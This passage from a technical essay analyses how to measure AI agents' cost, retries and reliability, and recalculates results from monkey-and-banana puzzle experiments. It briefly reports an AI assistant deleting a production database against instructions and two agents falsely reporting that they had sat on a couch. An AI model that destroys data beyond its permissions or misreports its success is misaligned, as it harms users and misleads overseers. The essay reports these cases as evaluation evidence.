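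An average can also hide the risk of missing a deadline. If every trial takes exactly the time in the table, the quick agent can fit two trials into 100 seconds and succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the careful agent. In 160 seconds, the quick agent can fit four trials and succeeds 94% of the time, while the careful agent still has time for only one.

### Expected running time and cost-of-pass

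Researchers in numerical optimization have used the same calculation for decades to test programs that search for the input at which a function has its lowest value. Such a program can fail by getting stuck far from that input. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes the measure, usually called expected running time, and traces it to a 1997 paper by Price. It is the total number of function evaluations in all runs, including the failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. Hansen and colleagues count evaluations instead of seconds because seconds also depend on the computer and the programming language.

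They favor the measure because it fixes the goal and compares the resources needed to reach it, so a result such as "seven times faster" has a clear meaning on any problem. The alternative is to fix the budget and compare the quality of the results, but a result twice as good may be easy to reach on one problem and nearly impossible on another.

Hansen and colleagues also simulate restarts. They draw recorded runs at random, with replacement, until they draw a success, and then add up the runtimes of all the runs drawn. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of total runtimes. A developer with 100 recorded agent trials could use the same method to estimate the chance of meeting a deadline.

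*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It defines cost-of-pass, for each problem, as the average dollar cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. To keep averages finite, Erol and colleagues assume that the user can hire a human expert instead, and they count the expert's price whenever it is lower. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with o3-mini. Llama's figure may reflect the expert's price more than the model's performance. They also found that having a model vote among several answers or revise its own work rarely paid for itself, but they tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

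*Efficient Agents* (2025) measures the cost-of-pass of agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web and working with files. It tested three step limits on a GPT-4.1 agent that revised its plan before every step.

| Step limit | Questions solved | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.8% | 88,000 | 210,000 |
| 8 | 52.7% | 171,000 | 324,000 |
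| 12 | 53.3% | 243,000 | 456,000 |

The last column divides the tokens per attempt by the success rate. Tokens are a more reliable measure here than dollars, because the paper gives two different costs for the same 12-step run, $0.705 and $0.521. The agent with the lowest step limit solved the fewest questions but used less than half as many tokens per success as the agent with the highest. However, repeating four-step attempts would not necessarily solve a typical question for 210,000 tokens.

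### When the chance of success differs between tasks

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. A benchmark's success rate is an average over many tasks, so using it as r can badly underestimate the time and tokens that retrying takes.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another. It needs an average of 1.1 trials to solve the first and 10 to solve the second, so the average across both tasks is 5.6. Estimating this from the average success rate of 50% gives only two trials. That method underestimates the average whenever the success rates differ, because hard tasks add more trials than easy tasks save. If the agent can never solve one of the tasks, the average is infinite.

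A failure is also evidence that the task is hard. If a user picks one of these two tasks at random and the agent fails, there is a 90% chance that the task is the hard one. The chance of success on the next trial of the same task falls from 50% to 18%.

Results in *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of training software agents, fit this pattern. Before training, the model needed five attempts per task to solve half of 500 tasks. If every attempt at every task had had the same chance of success, the model would have solved at least 71% within nine attempts, but it solved fewer than 60%. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, or later attempts must have been less likely to succeed.

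*FC-SWE* also avoids the problem by reporting how many tokens per task an agent needs to solve a given share of the tasks. This figure stays finite even if the agent never solves some of them. After training, the model needed 3.2 million tokens per task to solve half of the tasks, down from about 8.2 million, and 5.1 million to solve 60%, down from 13.6 million.

In the GAIA results, the four-step agent used about 125,000 tokens per success on the easiest questions and 917,000 on the hardest. The overall figure of 210,000 is accurate for a batch in which the agent attempts each question once, but it is a poor estimate of how many tokens retrying would use on any particular question.

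Differences between tasks are also the main reason to switch to a higher reasoning effort after a failure. If each setting had the same chance of success on every task, a user should use the setting with the lowest cost-to-success for every trial. When tasks differ, a failure suggests that the lower-effort setting is less likely to work on this task than it first seemed.

Trials of a single task can influence each other as well. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on its first trial and keeps notes on what went wrong, which raise its chance to 80% on every later trial. It then needs about 1.6 trials on average to succeed, compared with two if its chance had stayed at 50%. If the notes are misleading and reduce its later chances to 25%, it needs three on average.

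### When the agent can't tell that it has failed

Like escalation, retrying depends on a reliable check of the result. Suppose a test accepts every correct result but also accepts 20% of wrong ones, and the user stops at the first accepted result. The chance that this result is correct is

r / (r + 0.2(1 − r)).

The accepted result is correct 98% of the time for the careful agent and 83% of the time for the quick one. Retrying doesn't make the quick agent as dependable, because each additional failed attempt is another chance for the faulty test to pass a wrong result. The faulty test also makes the quick agent look faster, reducing its average time from 80 seconds to 67, because some wrong results end the search early.

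An agent's own report can be a poor test of success. In another Arena task, an agent had to find a couch and sit on it. Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both stopped after reporting that they were seated, but neither passed the simulator's hidden check. A user who relied on these reports would have had no reason to retry.

### Step limits, giving up and rare successes

A failed trial uses more time and tokens the later it ends. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its trials, always at step 50, and repeats the same actions until the step limit in the other half. With a limit of 300 steps, it needs 50 + 300 = 350 steps per success. With a limit of 60, it needs 110, although it behaves the same way.

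Tanabe (2021), in *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization*, considers expected running time unreliable for this reason when programs stop under different rules. Tanabe prefers x_s / r, which treats failed runs as if they took as many steps as successful ones. In the example, this gives 100 steps with either limit. It is useful for comparing programs whose limits a tester chose arbitrarily. But if a user lets failed trials run to step 300, the original formula better describes the steps that user needs, because it counts the steps in those failed trials. Neither measure is fully independent of the limit, since a low limit can turn slow successes into failures.

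Giving up early can save time or tokens if the user can retry. Suppose an agent partway through a trial has a chance q of finishing it successfully by using a further amount d of time or tokens. Let C be the expected amount needed to reach success from a fresh start. The user can expect to spend C if the agent gives up now and d + (1 − q)C if it continues, so continuing is better only if d is less than qC. For the quick agent, C is 80 seconds, so a trial that needs another 30 seconds is worth finishing only if its chance of success is above 37.5%.

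When no trial succeeds, the formula gives an infinite cost-to-success, but the data show only that success is rare. After 100 failures in 100 trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. The cost-to-success is then probably at least 33 times the average cost of a trial, with no known upper limit. Tanabe replaces such missing values with ten times the worst value among the programs tested, so an average can be calculated, but it depends on an arbitrary number. The expert's price used in cost-of-pass is more meaningful if the user would really hire an expert.

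Estimates based on few successes are also very uncertain. With three successes in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, so a success could take from 12 to 160 trials on average. With 50 successes in 100, the range is only 1.7 to 2.5 trials. Hansen and colleagues note that four successes in 15 runs aren't significantly different from none in 15 at the usual 5% level. In a small test, one agent can therefore have an infinite estimated time- or tokens-to-success and another a modest one, even if they are equally good.

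### Running several trials at once

A user in a hurry can start several trials at the same time. If each of m trials takes t seconds and uses x tokens, and all of them run to the end, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)^m. The expected costs are then

time-to-success = t / (1 − (1 − r)^m),

tokens-to-success = m x / (1 − (1 − r)^m).

Running three quick agents in parallel reduces the expected time from 80 seconds to 46 but raises the expected tokens from 40,000 to about 69,000. When more than one trial succeeds, the extra successes are wasted. Stopping the other trials as soon as one succeeds saves some of those tokens if the trials differ in length. Each trial also needs its own copy of the environment, so parallel trials work for editing a copy of some software but not for ordering coffee for a real shop.

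### When a failure does damage

So far, a failure has cost only the time and tokens of the failed trial. Often someone must also undo its effects before the agent can try again. Let each failure add a penalty F, in the same units as the other costs. The expected cost becomes

cost-to-success = x_s + (1/r − 1)(x_f + F).

Let C₁ and r₁ be the cost-to-success without penalties and the success rate of the more reliable agent, and C₂ and r₂ those of the less reliable one. The more reliable agent is the better choice when

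C₁ + (1/r₁ − 1)F < C₂ + (1/r₂ − 1)F,

which means

F > (C₁ − C₂) / (1/r₂ − 1/r₁).

For the careful and quick agents, this is (111.1 − 80) / (2 − 1.11) = 35 seconds. If restoring the environment takes a minute after each failure, the careful agent is faster overall.

If the user gets only one attempt, the careful agent takes 60 seconds longer but fails 40 percentage points less often, so it is better if a failure loses the user more than 60 / 0.4 = 150 seconds. This threshold is lower with retries because each failure of the quick agent already leads to another trial.

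Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use the one-attempt version. They add the cost of running a model, a price for waiting and a price for each error. If waiting cost nothing, reasoning models were better than other models on difficult mathematics problems once an error cost more than $0.01. If waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10. The models are old, but the thousandfold difference shows how strongly the choice can depend on the value of time. Zellinger and Thomson advise companies to use the most powerful model in most cases, because errors usually cost far more than computation. This advice is weaker where a reliable test can catch an error and the user can retry cheaply.

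As the failure penalty F grows, it outweighs any difference in time or tokens, and ranking agents by expected cost becomes the same as ranking them by success rate. If a failure is irreversible, the agent cannot try again, so time-to-success has no meaning. The user then needs to know the probability of completing all the planned tasks without a failure. For ten independent tasks, this probability is about 35% if the success rate per task is 90%, and about 90% if it is 99%.

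An agent's failures can also differ enormously in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If one failure in 100 costs $10,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average penalty per failure, F, is $100. But a test with 20 failures would most likely include none of the expensive ones, so the tester would set F to zero.

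### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common measures describe repeated trials without including their cost. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. For independent trials of one task,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k,

pass^k = r^k.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is almost 100%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 59%. Pass@5 is the useful measure for a programmer who can test five proposed fixes and keep one that works. A company whose agent handles the same kind of refund request every day needs it to succeed each time, so pass^5 is more useful there.

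When there are several tasks, testers calculate these values for each task and then average them. Agents with the same average success rate can have very different results, as the following table shows for agents that each face two tasks.

| Success rates on the two tasks | Average trials per success | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 2 | 97% | 3% | 0 |
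| 90% and 10% | 5.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.64 |
| 100% and 0% | infinite | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The last column is outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is one if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and zero if it succeeds half the time. Retrying doesn't help an agent with perfect outcome consistency, because it gets the same result each time. When results vary, a user who needs one success and can recognize it can keep retrying, but a user who needs the agent to work every time can't rely on it.

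Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They divide reliability into four parts:

- *Consistency* is how similar repeated runs are. Besides outcomes, it covers the choice and order of actions and the use of resources. The resource score is e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities as a share of their mean. If each typically varies by 50%, the score is 0.61.
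- *Robustness* is how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data arrive in a different format, or someone rewords the instructions. The score is the accuracy under the change divided by the normal accuracy, up to a maximum of one.
- *Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent is well *calibrated* if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it gives an 80% chance. It *discriminates* well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
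- *Safety* covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as those against destructive actions, and how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, were tested on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, so models often failed tasks that they could solve. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in varying order.

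Most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but just rewording the instructions made many of them do worse. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Discrimination matters for retries because a user can't rely on an agent's confidence to decide which results to reject if the agent is as confident in its failures as in its successes.

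Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. When an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to zero, yet most users would prefer the improved agent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because they failed the same tasks every time. Five attempts per task also give only a rough estimate, since an agent that succeeds exactly half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of zero. Low consistency is therefore good evidence that one run is a poor guide to the next, but weaker evidence that newer models are no more dependable than older ones.

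### How much failed trials consume

The Arena's results contain enough detail to calculate the cost of failures. In its planning tasks, each of the ten models attempted 157 household, navigation and science tasks once. GPT-6 Astra solved 126. Its successful episodes used 116,435 tokens on average and its failed ones 591,162, about five times as many. The tokens per success were

116,435 + (157/126 − 1) × 591,162 ≈ 262,000,

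more than twice the average for a successful episode. Although only a fifth of its episodes failed, they consumed 55.5% of its tokens.

For the other models, failures consumed an even larger share. One group of 13 tasks, called HumanCLAW, strongly affects these figures. The agent has to move a simulated body through a building and, in eight of the tasks, sit down on something. The table shows six of the models with and without that group.

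| Model | Tasks solved, of 157 | Tokens used in failures | Without HumanCLAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 126 | 55.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 110 | 64.0% | 33.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 64.9% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76 | 74.9% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49 | 83.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 30 | 94.3% | 85.8% |

HumanCLAW allowed up to 101 rounds and two million tokens per episode, while several other groups allowed eight rounds and 320,000 tokens. None of the ten models solved any of the eight sitting tasks, so the higher limit mostly made failed episodes longer. On the ALFRED benchmark's household tasks, GPT-6 Astra's failures used slightly fewer tokens than its successes. Even with HumanCLAW excluded, the weaker models spent most of their tokens on failures, mainly because they failed most of the tasks.

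Other studies also find that failed runs use more resources. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which tested a single software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median successful run used 81,510. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that failed coding tasks consumed more resources than successful ones. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so the second result doesn't show that a failed attempt uses more resources than a successful attempt at the same task. The first result isn't affected by differences between tasks, but it combines several models and harnesses.

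*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* argues for calculating costs only from successful runs and reporting failures separately, because an average over both describes neither. This is reasonable for readers who want to know what a finished job cost, but a user who retries until the job is done also pays for the failures. Publishing the success rate and the average costs of a success and a failure serves both groups, because they can then calculate the cost-to-success.

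Excluding failures from a comparison can hide most of a difference between agents or create one. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) presents a robot agent that uses 65% fewer tokens, but its efficiency comparison covers only the tasks that both this agent and its rival solved. Across all successful and failed episodes on the simpler tasks, the new agent cost $0.96 per episode and the rival $0.94, partly because both agents' failed episodes came close to the limit of 40 model calls.

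### Why tokens are not money

Token prices can differ widely between models. At the September 2026 list prices in *OpenRUA* (2026), input and output tokens each cost five times as much on GPT-6 Astra as on Claude Sonnet 5. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore read and write four times as many tokens as one running on GPT-6 Astra and still cost less.

Prices within one model also depend on the type of token. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* gives September 2026 prices for GPT-6 Astra of $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for input the provider had already stored and $50 for output. Storing new input for later calls raised its price to $12.50. At these prices, a task in which an agent reads one million tokens and writes 10,000 costs $10.50 if the provider stores nothing and about $2.10 if 95% of the input comes from storage. The discount for stored input varies between models.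 *OpenRUA* lists stored input at a tenth of the price of new input on Claude Opus 5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1.

An agent that uses fewer tokens can cost more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools had returned to an agent. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns finding out what was missing and reading it again. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) addresses this by separating three figures: the actual bill, the bill without the discount for stored input, and the cost if both models had the same price per token. The third is closer to a comparison of how much text the agents processed.

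*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run on a coding problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest run by the same model on the same problem. Time can be even harder to compare than cost. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* counts model calls instead of seconds because the response time of a shared service varied too much between calls. A measured time-to-success may therefore partly reflect how busy the provider was.

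## Robustness to difficulty: the monkey-and-banana experiments

Success rate, time-to-success and tokens-to-success describe an agent at one level of difficulty. Developers also need to know how quickly these figures get worse as tasks get harder. Robustness to difficulty is how slowly an agent's success rate falls when a task becomes harder in a specified way. A more robust agent can still be worse at hard tasks. For example, an agent that falls from 40% to 35% is more robust than one that falls from 95% to 60%, but it succeeds less often at both levels. An agent that never succeeds would look perfectly robust, because its success rate can't fall.

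### Setting difficulty and inferring it

A task may be called "harder" because its designer has added something, such as a second platform for the monkey to climb, or because agents fail it more often. These two criteria don't always agree. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) points out that models can easily do some work that would take a person days, while a simple interactive text screen can stop an agent completely. It recommends using tests on models to diagnose difficulty, but not to define it.

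*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out that difficulty inferred from failures depends on which agents were tested, and that a task may be hard on a single attempt but much easier when several are allowed. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) combines the two approaches by measuring difficulty as agents' success rate and predicting that rate from properties of the code, the correct solution and the task description. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) argues for estimating difficulty before any agent runs, so that designers can build well-balanced tests without first using a lot of computation.

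*Agent psychometrics* (2026) places agents and tasks on a common scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the simplest version of that theory, an agent with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The paper treats an agent's ability as the sum of one part for the model and one for the harness. If a single number described each agent and each task, the agents would rank in the same order on every task. Their ranking varies across the monkey puzzles, so no single scale of difficulty fully describes their results.

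### Six agents and 15 puzzles

Jia and colleagues gave six agents 100 trials each on 15 versions of the puzzle, which they call scenes. The agents differ in what the harness adds to the basic loop.

| Agent | What the harness adds |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing |
| ReAct | Written reasoning before every action |
| MLDT | A static plan |
| OR | On-demand reasoning |
| ORN | On-demand reasoning and notes |
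| PlanORN | On-demand reasoning, notes and a plan the agent can replace |

The researchers took ReAct and MLDT from earlier work and designed the last three agents themselves. They don't name the language model behind the agents, so it's hard to tell how far the results apply to current models.

In the easy puzzle, the monkey climbs one small box to reach a platform. In the medium puzzle, it has to climb a small box and then a large one. The hard puzzle has two platforms at different heights, and the monkey can reach the second only if it carries an extra small box up to the first.

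The delayed effects in these puzzles come from early choices, such as leaving the extra box on the ground, and from damage that the monkey can't undo. Nothing arrives after a fixed wait, unlike an order in the coffee shop, so the results provide little evidence about how agents handle timed delays.

Two complications make the puzzles less predictable: the simulator shows a box's size only when the monkey is near it, and a box may collapse permanently when the monkey climbs onto it. The researchers built each puzzle with neither complication, with one, and with both, for a grid of 12 scenes. The other three scenes contain two bananas.

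At the easy level, every agent succeeded in at least 90% of trials in all four versions. The next two tables show the percentage of successful trials at the other levels, with scene numbers in the headings.

| Medium puzzle | Neither (2) | Hidden sizes (8) | Collapsing boxes (11) | Both (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 86 | 66 | 30 | 3 |
| MLDT | 85 | 60 | 40 | 12 |
| ReAct | 87 | 86 | 57 | 68 |
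| OR | 97 | 94 | 82 | 78 |
| ORN | 81 | 88 | 47 | 72 |
| PlanORN | 85 | 100 | 67 | 89 |

| Hard puzzle | Neither (3) | Hidden sizes (9) | Collapsing boxes (12) | Both (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLDT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | 53 | 50 | 33 | 18 |
| OR | 37 | 40 | 26 | 27 |
| ORN | 39 | 32 | 22 | 24 |
| PlanORN | 66 | 56 | 50 | 32 |

With 100 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 14 points.

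### Failing with everything in view

Basic and MLDT failed every trial of the hard puzzle, even in Scene 3, where the agent can always see the box sizes and the boxes never collapse. Jia and colleagues say that MLDT's success rate drops to nearly zero when the environment violates the assumptions of classical planning, which are complete knowledge, a static world and predictable actions. Scene 3 violates none of these assumptions, so hidden information can't have caused the failures there. A likelier cause is that the puzzle requires bringing a box that has no use until the monkey reaches the first platform.

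Their explanation fits the medium puzzle much better. There, Basic fell from 86% to 3% and MLDT from 85% to 12% when both complications were present, although the kind of layout was the same.

Giving up early may also have played a large part. A monkey that has forgotten the box can climb down and fetch it in a few extra steps. In Scene 3, Basic and MLDT used 27 and 28 of their 300 steps on average, while ReAct and PlanORN each used 84. Written reasoning and revised plans may have helped ReAct and PlanORN find the solution, or just kept them trying longer. Running the scene again without the option to give up would help separate the two explanations.

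### Damage matters more than hidden sizes

The four agents that sometimes solved the hard puzzle made 400 attempts at each version. They succeeded in 49% of attempts with neither complication, 45% with hidden sizes, 33% with collapsing boxes and 25% with both. The drop from 49% to 45% could easily be due to chance, unlike the drop to 33%. Collapsing boxes also reduced performance more than hidden sizes did in the medium puzzle.

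An agent can learn a hidden size by walking over to look, but a collapsed box stays collapsed, and a route that used to work may become impossible. The agent then has to notice the change and find a new route, perhaps with an additional box.

In the medium puzzle with boxes that could collapse, both agents did better when the boxes' sizes were also hidden. PlanORN's success rate rose from 67% to 89%, and ORN's from 47% to 72%. These gains are too large to be chance, yet hiding information shouldn't make a puzzle easier. Perhaps it prompted the agents to inspect the boxes more carefully, or perhaps the scenes differ in some other way. The grid therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of each source of difficulty, and small differences between its columns deserve little weight.

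### The best agent and the most robust one

PlanORN had the highest success rate in every version of the hard puzzle, but OR's fell the least. From Scene 3 to Scene 15, which has both complications, OR fell by 10 percentage points, ORN by 15, PlanORN by 34 and ReAct by 35. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between OR's decline and PlanORN's.

Part of the gap comes from measuring the decline in percentage points, because an agent that starts at 37% has less room to fall than one that starts at 66%. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, partly corrects for this. PlanORN's odds fell to about a quarter of their original value, and OR's to about five-eighths. OR still declined less, but PlanORN would be the better choice in any of these four scenes if only success mattered.

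The agents rank differently when the puzzle itself gets harder and both complications are turned off. From Scene 1 to Scene 3, PlanORN fell from 100% to 66%, the smallest drop of any agent, while OR fell from 100% to 37%. OR handled uncertainty well but struggled when it had to prepare for a later step, so it makes more sense to report robustness separately for each kind of difficulty.

Jia and colleagues describe PlanORN's decline as gradual and controlled. Over their five hardest scenes, PlanORN fell from 89% to 32%, a slightly larger drop in percentage points than any other agent's, though it stayed above the others throughout.

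The abstract reports an improvement of up to 32 percentage points on the most challenging version. In Scene 15, PlanORN succeeded in 32% of trials, while Basic and MLDT never succeeded, so the reported improvement appears to be PlanORN's lead over those two agents. In the same scene, PlanORN led ReAct by 14 points and OR by five.

### Notes that didn't help

ORN differs from OR only in keeping notes, so comparing them tests the effect of notes fairly directly. ORN succeeded less often than OR in 12 of the 15 scenes, equally often in one, and one or two percentage points more often in the other two. Across all scenes, OR succeeded in 78% of trials and ORN in 72%.

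ORN had a lower success rate than OR in all five scenes of medium difficulty. This doesn't support Jia and colleagues' conclusion that notes brought limited improvements, mainly in some of those scenes.

They blame outdated notes, which is plausible for the largest loss. In Scene 11, where boxes can collapse but the agent can always see their sizes, notes reduced success from 82% to 47%. The agent can already see each box's current height there, so a note of it adds nothing and may be wrong. But notes also failed to help in Scenes 8 and 9, where the agent can't always see the sizes and the sizes never change. These scenes should suit notes best, yet ORN scored six and eight points below OR. Those differences are small enough to be chance, so they don't establish that notes did harm there.

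The replaceable plan did help. PlanORN beat ORN in 13 scenes, and by 24 to 28 points in three of the four hard ones. No agent had on-demand reasoning and a replaceable plan but no notes. Such an agent might have done even better than PlanORN, or the plan may have helped mainly by correcting the harm from bad notes.

### How one trial chose the hardest scenes

Jia and colleagues rank the scenes by the average success rate of all six agents and pick the five hardest. The ranking doesn't always match the difficulty the scenes were designed to have. Scene 6 is the hard version with two bananas, but it has no second platform. The agents solved it 96% of the time, compared with 81% for its medium counterpart, Scene 5.

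Scene 5 is also harder than it should be. Basic solved 50% of trials, compared with 86% in the ordinary medium puzzle, even though the second banana gives the monkey another way to succeed and an agent could ignore it. The researchers included two equal goals to test whether agents commit to one or switch between them, and switching would explain the drop.

The five hardest scenes by average success are Scenes 14, 3, 9, 12 and 15, and PlanORN has the highest success rate in all five. Scene 11 missed this list by one success, with 323 in 600 trials compared with 322 for Scene 14. In Scene 11, PlanORN solved 67% and OR solved 82%, so PlanORN would have led in only four of the five hardest scenes if Scene 11 had replaced Scene 14.

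How hard a scene looks also depends on which agents are included. Scene 14 looks hard mostly because the two weakest agents, Basic and MLDT, almost always failed it. Without them, the average success rate is 77% in Scene 14 and 63% in Scene 11, which makes Scene 11 clearly the harder of the two.

### Three measures, different winners

The table gives the success rate and time-to-success for the five scenes. It leaves out Basic and MLDT, which succeeded only in Scene 14.

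| Scene | ReAct | OR | ORN | PlanORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 68%, 1,259 s | 78%, 171 s | 72%, 384 s | 89%, 285 s |
| 3 | 53%, 2,013 s | 37%, 788 s | 39%, 1,085 s | 66%, 763 s |
| 9 | 50%, 3,251 s | 40%, 977 s | 32%, 3,366 s | 56%, 1,480 s |
| 12 | 33%, 4,671 s | 26%, 1,483 s | 22%, 1,777 s | 50%, 1,452 s |
| 15 | 18%, 10,446 s | 27%, 2,585 s | 24%, 4,490 s | 32%, 2,481 s |

PlanORN's lead in success rate is within the margin of error in some scenes. In Scene 15, PlanORN succeeded in 32% of trials and OR in 27%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about eight points in OR's favor to 18 in PlanORN's. The lead is more certain across the four hard scenes combined, where PlanORN solved 51% of its trials, ReAct 39% and OR 33%.

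OR had a clearly shorter time-to-success in Scenes 14 and 9. PlanORN was faster in the other three scenes, but only by 2% to 4%, effectively a tie. OR failed more often, but its shorter trials made up for this. In Scene 9, the average trial took 391 seconds with OR and 829 seconds with PlanORN.

Short failures can give an unreliable agent a better time-to-success than a more reliable one. In Scene 14, MLDT succeeded in 12% of trials and ReAct in 68%, yet MLDT's time-to-success was 362 seconds and ReAct's was 1,259. MLDT averaged 43 seconds per trial, mostly because it gave up quickly. It is a reasonable choice only if a user can restart the puzzle freely and accept roughly seven failures for each success.

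### Correcting the token figures

Many of the published tokens-to-success figures don't fit the formula and need recalculating. In Scene 3, for example, ReAct averaged 4.5 million tokens per trial and succeeded 53% of the time, which gives about 8.5 million tokens per success, but the published figure is 910,900.

The published figure does equal the average wherever an agent succeeded in every trial, so the error seems to be in how the calculation counts failed trials. The table shows the published and recalculated figures, in millions of tokens.

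| Scene | ReAct | OR | ORN | PlanORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.5 → 4.3 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 1.7 → 2.4 | 1.3 → 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 → 8.5 | 4.6 → 5.7 | 7.0 → 7.7 | 3.2 → 6.4 |
| 9 | 1.9 → 14.0 | 4.5 → 8.5 | 9.8 → 32.5 | 6.3 → 16.1 |
| 12 | 7.0 → 16.7 | 8.3 → 11.5 | 21.4 → 13.2 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| 15 | 16.3 → 41.1 | 17.4 → 23.7 | 30.4 → 45.4 | 17.9 → 26.6 |

ReAct needs the fewest tokens per success in four of the five scenes according to the published figures, but OR needs the fewest in all five once the figures are recalculated. The recalculation assumes that the published averages per trial are right, which seems likely because the time figures from the same trials fit the formula.

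PlanORN uses 2.4 times as many tokens as OR in Scene 14 and 1.9 times as many in Scene 9. In the other three scenes, OR uses only 11% to 15% fewer tokens than PlanORN, which could be due to chance.

These rankings assume that failures do no damage. In Scene 9, the penalty per failure at which PlanORN overtakes OR on time is

(1,480 − 977) / (1/0.40 − 1/0.56) ≈ 700 seconds.

PlanORN is the better choice if someone needs more than about 12 minutes to clean up after each failure. The threshold in Scene 14 is almost the same, also about 12 minutes (720 seconds). In tokens, the threshold in Scene 9 is 10.6 million per failure, which is more than PlanORN uses in an average trial.

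In each of the five easy scenes, however, Basic succeeded in at least 94% of trials. PlanORN took 2.4 to 3.1 times as long per trial and used 2.4 to 4.8 times as many tokens, for practically no gain. A developer who expects mostly easy tasks has little reason to add a plan and notes.

### Giving agents perfect help

The monkey experiments compare aids that the agent produces itself, which can be wrong. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents aids that were always right. If perfect help with one skill raises success a lot, lack of that skill probably caused many of the agent's failures.

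They used three simple worlds whose size they could vary:

- In ListWorld, the agent removes items from a list, working from left to right. Each removal changes the positions of the remaining items, and the agent can't undo a mistake.
- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a value, and sees the branches below a point only by asking for them.
- In GridWorld, it crosses a fully visible grid while avoiding holes.

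Software could supply the next step of an optimal plan or an accurate summary of the current state, and it could also delete the history and leave only that summary. Most of the tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and with their built-in reasoning mode turned off, so the results may not hold for current frontier models.

The most useful aid depended on the world. Deleting the history helped most in ListWorld, where old positions are misleading, but hurt performance in GridWorld, where planning hints helped. The state summary helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't explored, and did little in GridWorld.

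Notes are meant to provide something close to an accurate summary of the state. TreeWorld shows that such a summary can be valuable, so ORN's poor results are stronger evidence against the notes its model wrote and kept than against keeping a record at all.

The same experiment bears on Chattopadhayay and Halder's proposal to show a model its belief and hide the log. In these worlds, the summary contained everything the agent needed for an optimal decision, so deleting the history should have done no harm. Deleting it helped the two smaller Qwen3 models but hurt the two larger ones. Larger models may be better at ignoring clutter, and may benefit from their earlier reasoning.

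Planning hints improved results in most settings, although they helped Gemma 3 and GPT-4o little in ListWorld. Each hint supplies part of the plan, because it describes a small task whose completion is always an optimal move. An agent that writes its own plan probably won't improve as much.

Rakhsha and colleagues found another reason why success collapses in long tasks. Even where agents almost never finished, more than 60% of their individual actions were optimal, but occasional errors ruin most long tasks if every step has to be right, as with the coffee shop's 1,000 forms. This applies fully to ListWorld. In the monkey puzzle, it applies more to the scenes where boxes collapse than to Scene 3, where the monkey can climb down and try again.

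### When someone else finds the route

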